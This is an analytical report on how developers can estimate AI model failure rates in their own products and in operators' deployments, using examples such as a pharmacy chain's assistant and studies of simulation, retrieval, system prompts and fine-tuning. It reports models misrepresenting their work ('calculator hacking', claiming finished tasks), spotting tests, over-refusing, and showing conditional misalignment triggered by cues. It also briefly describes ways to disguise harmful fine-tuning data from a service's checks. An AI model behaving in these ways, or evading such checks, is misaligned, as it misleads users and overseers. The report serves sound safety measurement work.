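Even if an operator's users asked for the same kinds of things as the developer's own users, in the same proportions, the developer could not assume the same failure rate. One reason is that the categories are broad. Anthropic points out that "debugging" in O*NET covers both a small error in one function and the overhaul of a whole codebase. Similarly, a question about one medicine and a question about nine interacting medicines could fall under a single heading.

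Success rates also differ between experienced and new users. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also allowed for model, purpose and country. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got poor results may have left before six months. The pharmacy chain's patients would mostly be new to its assistant, and many would not have chosen to use a language model at all.

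The failure rate also depends on what happens after the model's first mistake. Suppose Claude answers the same questions about medicines on Claude.ai and in the pharmacy chain's product, and gets 4% of first answers wrong in both. If half of the affected Claude.ai users notice the error and get a correct answer by asking again, 2% of Claude.ai conversations end in failure. If the chain's patients accept the first answer, the chain's rate is 4%. If a pharmacist instead reviews each answer before the patient sees it and catches three-quarters of the errors, the rate is 1%. The Index's data would not distinguish these three cases.

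## What does a failure rate measured on the developer's own traffic say about operators' deployments?

The best published evidence suggests that a developer can predict failure rates in its own chat product fairly well. That evidence comes from Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026 for estimating, before a new model's release, how often it will misbehave in ChatGPT. The method does not cover operators' products, and a developer usually lacks what it would need to extend the method to them.

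### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use. They pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and delete the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, checks the reply for it. The share of replies it marks is the forecast rate. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations and compares the two rates.

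OpenAI's older tests don't directly measure how often models fail in real traffic. One of them, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so a model's score shows how it handles hard cases but not how often they come up. Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed nearly all the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

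The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models in the GPT-5 series. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven involve content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. In GPT-5.4, inventing facts was the most common behaviour, at 322 per 100,000 replies, while half the behaviours occurred fewer than 20 times per 100,000.

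For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. The team made its estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. After seeing the outcomes, it also corrected two mistakes in its comparisons, and both corrections made its method look worse.

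OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of restricted content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

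The simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, because many rates barely changed. It came closer than that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer on 8 of them.

According to OpenAI, some errors were roughly ten times larger than the median. The largest for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

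To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any gap between the replayed and real failure rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what people were asking. OpenAI can reduce the simulation errors for ChatGPT because it runs the product and can copy its workings more closely. Doing the same for an operator's product is harder because the developer doesn't run most of it.

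OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

All of these figures come from a sample that contains only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes API traffic, the ChatGPT plan for large companies, OpenAI's own staff, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. It therefore contains none of the pharmacy chain's conversations, nor any in which a patient uploaded a photo of a prescription to ChatGPT.

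### Replaying a conversation that uses tools

When a model calls tools during a replay, something has to return results. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the harm it wants to predict could happen during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, the tool simulator, make up the results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent, using only tasks for which they had the complete code. The simulator needed four kinds of material to produce convincing results. The table lists them alongside what a developer would need to replay the pharmacy chain's refill orders.

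| What the simulator had for Codex | The equivalent for the pharmacy chain | Would the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original task, including the tools' results | The stored requests, with past orders and their results | Only if it runs the model and keeps the text |
| The code as it stood at the time, in a container where commands could run | The prescription records and the ordering system as they stood when the patient wrote | No |
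| A database of past tool calls and results from other conversations | Other patients' orders and their results | Only if it keeps the text and may use it this way |
| Read-only access to network services | Read-only access to the chain's live systems | Only if the chain grants it |

A second model then compared real and simulated versions of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of material and 49.5% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell the versions apart. Later simulations were slightly less convincing, with rates of about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

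The developer could still replay some of the chain's traffic if it had kept the requests. The first request contains all the information the model had when it placed the order. If the new model orders the same prescription as the old one, the recorded result still applies. If it orders a different one, the simulator has to predict whether the chain's system would have accepted it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents a simulation of internal Codex use as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra took 34 actions that a user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic,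 which came from several models.

Results for the previous model also show that failure rates can depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports two simulations comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. In simulated ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often. In simulated internal coding work, it more often took the kind of serious unwanted action that OpenAI later counted for Astra, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored the model's real internal use. The two simulations count different failures, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer that looked only at its chat product would have seen mostly reassuring results, even though operators building coding agents had reason to worry.

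### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on the simulation method at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with failure rates in ChatGPT.

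Forecasts from the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect. In the main study, which used three of the models, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat, at close to the rate seen in ChatGPT, although no conversation from 2023 could have contained it.

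WildChat did badly on more agentic behaviours. For the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about what a tool returned, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model is being dishonest. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on the dishonesty categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

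Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat comparison is the closest published test of whether failure rates carry over from one group of users to another, and for ordinary chat they roughly did. But both groups were using a general chatbot, and Sheahan and Carroll applied the same OpenAI safeguards and graders to both. An operator's product would differ in all of these ways. An outsider who replayed WildChat also couldn't tell whether the resulting rates were right, because only OpenAI has the ChatGPT rates. Nobody has published a similar check against operators' traffic.

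Comparisons between models seem safer to rely on than absolute rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts through their APIs and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misbehaviour. Their ranking almost matched the published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, for the 11 models that appear in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though replacing it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the order.

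### Adding the deployments up

Even if a developer knows the failure rate in its own product exactly, it needs two more things to work out how often its model fails everywhere: each deployment's share of total use and each deployment's failure rate. If w is a deployment's share of all the model's replies and r is its failure rate, then:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The shares add up to 1. Shares and rates have to use the same unit, such as replies.

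Suppose a developer knows the failure rates for its own products and for the API traffic it can read, but knows nothing about the rest, such as traffic through Bedrock or from customers with zero data retention.

| Traffic | Share of replies | Failures per 100,000 replies | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own products | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| API traffic it can read | 25% | 20 | 5 |
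| Traffic it cannot read | 15% | Unknown | 0 to 15,000 |

The first two rows add up to 11 failures per 100,000, which is the overall rate if the model never fails on the unseen traffic. If it always fails there, the unseen traffic adds 15,000 and the overall rate is 15,011. Without further assumptions, the developer can say only that the rate is between these two.

It's implausible that the unseen 15% of the model's traffic always fails, so a lower maximum is reasonable. If that traffic fails at most 200 times per 100,000, ten times the rate in the readable API traffic, it adds at most 30 per 100,000 to the overall rate, and the upper limit falls to 41. The developer still has to justify that maximum of 200. The overall rate would double from 11 to 22 if the unseen traffic failed about 73 times per 100,000, which is less than four times the rate in the readable API traffic.

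A better forecast for the developer's own products would narrow the range much less. An error of the median size, a factor of 1.5, would change their contribution from 6 to between 4 and 9. But if the error were as large as the one for calculator hacking, with a true rate 21 times the forecast of 10, those products alone would contribute 126. Once the model is in use, the developer can correct such an error by measuring its own products directly, but it can't do this for traffic it doesn't see.

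An overall rate can also hide a very bad deployment. Suppose a small operator accounts for 0.01% of all replies, and 5% of its replies fail. Those failures add only 0.5 per 100,000 (0.0001 × 5,000) to the overall rate. That is one in 200,000, the lowest rate OpenAI's method can measure.

An average failure rate puts only a loose limit on any one operator's rate. If the small operator's traffic is part of the API traffic that the developer can read, it makes up 0.04% of that traffic (0.01% ÷ 25%). The average failure rate across that traffic is 20 per 100,000 replies. If all of those failures happened in this operator's product, its rate would be 20 ÷ 0.0004, which is 50,000 per 100,000, or half of its replies. The operator's rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 50%.

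The developer could find such an operator by counting failures for each account. In a random sample of 200,000 readable API replies, it would expect about 40 failures. About a tenth of those failures would come from this operator, even though it would account for only 80 of the sampled replies, or one in 2,500. That would be a good reason to contact the operator. However, a privacy rule like the one in Anthropic's Index would hide the pattern.

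### Reweighting the developer's own results

If a developer knows what an operator's users ask about, it can adjust for the difference. It works out a failure rate for each type of question in its own product and then averages those rates using the operator's mix of questions. This is called reweighting:

estimated rate for the operator = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₖfₖ

Here q is the share of the operator's questions that are of a given type, and f is the failure rate for that type in the developer's own product.

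Suppose 5% of the questions in the developer's own product are about medicines, and the model fails on 48 per 100,000 of those and 8 per 100,000 of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 48 + 0.95 × 8 = 10 per 100,000, as in the table. At the pharmacy chain, 90% of questions are about medicines, and the rest are about things like opening hours. The reweighted estimate for the chain is 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 8 = 44 per 100,000. This is more than four times the rate in the developer's product, so the adjustment is worth making if the conditions behind it hold.

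One condition for reweighting is that the developer has sampled every type of question the operator receives. If nobody uses the developer's chat product to order a refill, the developer has no failure rate for refill orders, and reweighting can't supply one. Rare types cause a milder version of this problem. If a type makes up 0.1% of the developer's traffic, a sample of 200,000 replies contains only about 200 replies of that type. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, which is too loose to be much use to an operator whose users ask about nothing else. The developer could sample the rare type more heavily and correct for it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures, but this works only for questions that appear in the developer's traffic.

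The questions within each type also have to be similar in the developer's product and the chain's. Suppose that in the developer's product, 90% of medicine questions are about one drug and the other 10% are about combinations of drugs, and that the model fails on 20 per 100,000 of the first kind and 300 per 100,000 of the second. The average is 48, as before. If half of the chain's medicine questions are about combinations, because its patients are older and take more drugs, the rate for medicine questions is 160. The estimate for the whole product then rises from 44 to about 145.

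Finer categories help, but a category such as "medicines" can't capture differences in wording between requests that mean the same thing, and those differences can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of a set of harmful requests 25 times without changing its meaning. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They studied requests for harmful content, so the wording of ordinary questions about tablets may matter less.

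The last condition, that the model is as likely to fail on a given question in the operator's product as in the developer's, is the hardest to meet. The figure of 44 is an estimate for the chain's patients typing their questions into the developer's own app. In the chain's product, the model also has the chain's instructions and leaflets, which might make the rate well below 44 or far above it. Reweighting can't show which, because it changes only how much each question counts.

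A failure rate measured on the developer's own traffic also reflects the instructions its products give the model. OpenAI says all its own products include a standard set designed to prevent the model from deceiving users. Instructions like these can have a large effect. In a set of deliberately difficult office tasks, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for the user's approval cut its rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. An operator that writes its own prompt from scratch may not get the benefit of the developer's instructions.

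### Which facts from operators would narrow the limits most

The gap between the lower and upper limits on the overall failure rate equals the unseen share of traffic multiplied by the highest failure rate that traffic could have. Evidence therefore narrows the gap most when it rules out a high failure rate across a large part of the unseen traffic.

A host could measure the failure rate in traffic the developer cannot see more easily than operators could one by one. Suppose a single host runs all of this traffic, which is 15% of the total, and reviewers find no failures in 3,000 replies drawn at random from it. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most 100 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. The unseen traffic then adds at most 15 per 100,000 to the overall rate. The upper limit on the overall rate falls from 15,011 to 26 per 100,000, and the developer does not have to assume a maximum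 for the unseen traffic. Reviewers would need to be able to recognise the failure from the text, and customers would have to let the host read the sample, which is the harder condition to meet.

Suppose the developer asks the largest operators instead. Ten of them have 1% of all replies each, and thousands of small operators share another 5%. Each of the ten bounds needs 99.5% confidence so that all of them hold together with 95% confidence. For a bound of 100 per 100,000, each large operator would have to check about 5,300 replies and find no failures. Together the ten would then add at most 10 per 100,000 to the overall rate, but the small operators could still add as many as 5,000, leaving an upper limit of 5,021. The 53,000 checked replies would limit the overall rate much less tightly than the host's 3,000, because none of them come from the small operators.

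The host's sample would give almost no information about any single product, however. An operator with 0.01% of all replies would have about two of the 3,000. To learn about the pharmacy chain's assistant, the developer needs a random sample of the chain's own conversations, with the number of failures and the total they came from. The resulting rate would not depend on the conditions for reweighting. The chain could improve the measurement by matching the sampled orders with the pharmacist's corrections at the counter, since a wrong strength can't be detected from the text alone.

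If the chain won't share conversations, the next most useful things it could share are its system prompt, tool descriptions and leaflets. The developer could then run its own users' medicine questions through the chain's set-up. The results would reflect the chain's instructions and documents, but not the way its patients ask questions. The chain could much more easily share its mix of question types, which reveals little about patients or how the product works. In the example, using that mix moves the estimate from 10 to 44, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the true figure is 5 or 500.

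## How much do instructions, retrieved documents and fine-tuning change a model's failure rate?

Instructions, retrieved documents and fine-tuning can each change a model's failure rate a great deal, but the effect varies by model. In one controlled experiment, adding Wikipedia passages multiplied one model's rate of unsafe answers by about 30 and did not change another's. In another, a chatbot that answered only from a trusted cancer website made up far less information than the same model did without the website.

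Most of these experiments measure how often a model answers requests it should refuse, such as how to build a bomb, which patients rarely ask a pharmacy's chatbot. The results are good evidence that an operator's additions matter, but they don't help much in estimating how often any one product fails.

### Instructions that make a model more cautious

Operators can easily write a system prompt that makes a model refuse more, but Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that getting it to refuse the right things is harder. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight groups, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing dangerous requests or asking about unclear ones. They gave ten open-weight models the same 850 requests, 600 harmful and 250 safe, under every prompt. Some of the safe requests looked dangerous.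 Because of the cost, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each.

A rise in refusals doesn't show that a model has become better at spotting harm, since a model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore used signal detection theory, which separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

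d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means the model refuses more of both.

The prompts mostly changed c, a model's threshold for refusing, while d′, its ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, depended mainly on the model. On average, c was 0.553 under the prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under those that put refusing first, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average in the study, the lower c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Spelling out the rules in more detail also made models refuse more, without reliably improving d′. A small language model graded the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105 replies from the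 three commercial models.

A prompt that targets one kind of attack can make a model's responses safer, but it can also make the model refuse more harmless questions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that a model has to piece together from a long text. Adding an instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information raised the share of safe responses from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its refusals of harmless but sensitive questions also rose from 4.7% to 11.7%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 2.3% to 13.3%.

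Whether the instruction is worth adding depends on who uses the product. If an operator's GPT-oss-20b assistant received 10,000 sensitive questions, 100 of them harmful in the way the researchers tested, the instruction would prevent 29 unsafe answers and cause about 690 needless refusals. If half of the questions were harmful, it would prevent 1,450 unsafe answers and cause 350 needless refusals.

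### Characters and warm voices

Many operators give the model a character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Lestat, with the same models playing no character. At the start of a conversation, the models in character answered more harmful questions and refused more harmless ones. Over more than 100 rounds, they came to refuse harmful questions about as often as the plain models did. When the conversation was about the character, they also refused more harmless questions. An operator that tests only opening messages would miss both changes.

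The character a model plays also affects its failure rate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far each of 275 roles moved a model's internal activity away from its usual assistant character, then tested the model with a harmful request. Models complied more often in roles that moved them further, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles moved them about equally far, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

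A pharmacy chain is more likely to want its model to sound friendly than to play a fictional character. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models', and on the medical questions alone it was 8.6 points higher. When the user's message expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points.

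Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to sound cold, using the same conversations, and the effect on their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking those two models to be warm in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training, but it still raised error rates by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

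The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, but they gave more wrong answers about medicines. An operator that tested only refusals would have concluded that the warm models were just as safe.

### Why harmless documents can produce unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether eleven models were safer when they used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with a trustworthy source than when they answered from memory. Each model received 5,592 harmful questions, once alone and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

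For 94.7% of the questions, An and colleagues' checks found nothing unsafe in any of the five paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each case arose.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents only | At least one unsafe document | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
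| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers more common, but they were too rare to explain the rise. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. Gemma's rate was low partly because it was bad at using documents and refused many questions, including 22.2% of harmless ones.

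An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents, and noticed two patterns. Models sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful use. For example, a model given a passage about police tracking cars by GPS gave advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not cover summarising sources, so a model that would refuse the question on its own handles it as a summarising task and answers as helpfully as possible. They did not test this explanation directly.

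In the comparison, the version with documents also had a different instruction, which told the model to answer from the documents. Some of the effect may be due to that wording.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of the possible causes by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The models received no documents, a set that included the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

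All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe. The other three models were about as safe with these documents as with none, or safer. Unrelated documents produced the safest answers of all, so longer text alone can't explain the increase in unsafe answers.

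For example, Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given documents on the same topic, it noted that they didn't contain the answer, and then gave a list of steps anyway.

Models given unrelated documents often declined because the documents lacked the information, without objecting to the question itself. That protection would disappear if the operator later added a document that contained the answer.

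Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical advice out of their questions because its limits are hard to define, and left out commercial models because the questions would break the terms of service. Their test therefore doesn't cover the pharmacy chain's subject or the models it would probably buy. The result also depends on the grader. Three classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers as unsafe.

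### A narrow product that fails less

Retrieval reduced hallucinations in a study of cancer chatbots, *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025). The researchers put 62 questions of the kind the public asks to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered from the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, from Google results, or with no sources. The website covered half of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, unsupported claims or errors that could cause medical harm.

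| Source of information | Model | Questions answered, of 62 | Hallucinations | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Information Service | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer Information Service | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| None | Both models together | 124 of 124 | 48 | 39% |

The last column shows the share of each chatbot's answers that contained hallucinations. The published rates are shares of all questions asked, which makes a chatbot that often declines to answer look better. On the 31 questions that the website did not cover, GPT-4 with Google had a published hallucination rate of 19%. But it answered only 16 of them, and 6 of those answers (38%) contained hallucinations, about the same rate as for the models without sources over all 62 questions.

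The gain from the trusted website is large by either count, but many questions went unanswered. GPT-4 with the website did not answer 9 of the 31 questions that the site covered. Its 22 answers contained no hallucinations, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Both models are now old, and two of the three researchers work for Japan's National Cancer Center, which runs the website.

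Operators can also add filters that block bad questions or answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend them, along with checks on the documents, but tested only the models' own safeguards. A filter can only reduce the number of bad answers that reach users, and an operator also has to count the good answers it blocks.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training examples are harmless. The usual source for this finding is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023), and others have since reproduced the effect with ordinary data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two small open models, one from Google and one from Meta, became substantially less safe after training on school maths problems, though less so than after training on harmful examples. An altered training method, designed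 to protect the parts of the model involved in refusing, preserved much more of the safety with little loss of maths performance.

Fine-tuning has this effect partly because it rewards a model for reproducing the examples. If none of them is a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusals depend on a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal, and that training on harmless examples disrupts it.

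The choice of examples matters too. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant refuses innocent questions about overdoses, and the chain fine-tunes it on good answers to them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which harmless examples weakened safety when the model's internal representations of them resembled those of harmful data.

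Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned to be warmer kept refusing but got more facts wrong, while the maths-trained models did their new task well but became less safe. After fine-tuning, an operator therefore needs to repeat its tests for each kind of failure.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

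Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples into harmful training data can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to put their answers in a Python template, the misaligned share was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

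A topic unrelated to computers can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These training sets are far worse than anything a careful operator would use, but they show how an operator could test a fine-tuned model, find no problem, and see one only after adding its own instructions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen training sets using the same procedure. They found that models with the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could misbehave in different ways.

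### Checks on fine-tuning services

A developer or host that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples before training and test the model afterwards, as Microsoft does on Azure, but neither check is enough alone. Harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals even though they pass an inspection for harmful content, and attackers can disguise harmful examples. *Safety Offset Learning* describes one method that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent, and another that pairs harmless requests with replies that first refuse and then comply.

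Dubiński and colleagues trained their models through OpenAI's API, including on recipe sets in which up to 30% of the dishes were poisonous. Unless OpenAI made an exception for them, its checks at the time didn't stop this. The recipe model would also have passed a standard test after training, because it misbehaved only when the conversation turned to fish or the sea. A better test would include prompts that resemble the training data and the operator's product. A fine-tuning service has the training data, but it may not know the system prompt and documents that the operator will use.

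Williams and colleagues, in their paper on regulating downstream developers, expect that governments will need to make the original developers reduce the risks from such changes, for instance by limiting what customers can modify. They warn that this could make developers too restrictive.

### From a benchmark to one product

The same experimental result can have very different consequences for different operators. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the pharmacy chain's 20,000 monthly conversations, or two a month, contains a harmful request like those An and colleagues used. If the chain used GPT-4o and the rates in the table held, adding documents would raise the expected number of unsafe answers from 0.07 to 0.26 a month, or about two more a year. If the leaflets also cut the rate of wrong answers to the chain's 18,000 monthly questions about medicines by one percentage point, patients would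 get 180 fewer wrong answers a month. For a general search assistant that received 200 harmful requests a month, adding documents would raise the expected number of unsafe answers from 7 to 26, which might well be too many to justify adding them.

A developer cannot multiply its own estimate for the chain by a standard factor for retrieval, because An and colleagues found very different ratios for different models. The reweighted estimate from the developer's own traffic was 44 failures per 100,000 replies. Multiplying it by Llama-3-8B's ratio gives about 1,350, and multiplying it by Gemma's gives 38. Both ratios also come from harmful requests, and nothing suggests that they apply to wrong doses.

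The effects don't simply add up. Most experiments change one thing at a time, while the chain writes instructions, adds leaflets and chooses a tone all at once. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o had a failure rate below 0.4% with the training alone, but 22.3% when the training was combined with a system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their results hold when a product adds conversation history, documents and tools.

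Comparing finished products avoids this problem but makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, researchers asked chatbots directly for health disinformation. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, produced none in 30 attempts, and Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-5, produced it in 14. The gap may come from Microsoft's additions, OpenAI's additions or the different model versions.

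The same applies to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), in which researchers simulated conversations with people in crisis. Companion apps such as Replika gave replies with at least five warning signs in 30% to 100% of the conversations, depending on the app and the simulated person. General assistants varied more, and Grok reached 100% for every simulated person at the most dangerous stage. The apps and assistants run on different models, so the study can't separate the effect of a companion's character from that of the underlying model. Measuring the effect of the pharmacy chain's additions would require sending the same patients' questions to the same model snapshot with and without them, and only the chain is sure to have both the questions and the additions.

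## What changes when the operator gives the model tools?

Tools let a model change things outside the conversation and work through many steps before it finishes. A model is an agent when software runs it this way, calling tools and returning the results to the model until a task is done. A failure rate per answer is a poor guide to how often an agent's tasks go wrong.

The pharmacy chain's assistant orders a refill with a single tool call. Suppose the chain builds a second assistant for its staff that reads doctors' letters each night, compares them with the prescription records, corrects the records and messages the branches. One night's batch takes 200 steps.

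### From steps to tasks

If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n steps fails is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step fails independently 0.1% of the time and one failure spoils the whole task, a model would spoil about 18% of 200-step batches. The same model would spoil about 1% of ten-step tasks and 63% of thousand-step tasks. Getting a 200-step batch down to a 1% failure rate would require a model that fails on about one step in 20,000.

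The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, that any mistake makes the whole task fail, and that nobody corrects mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses it only as a baseline. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

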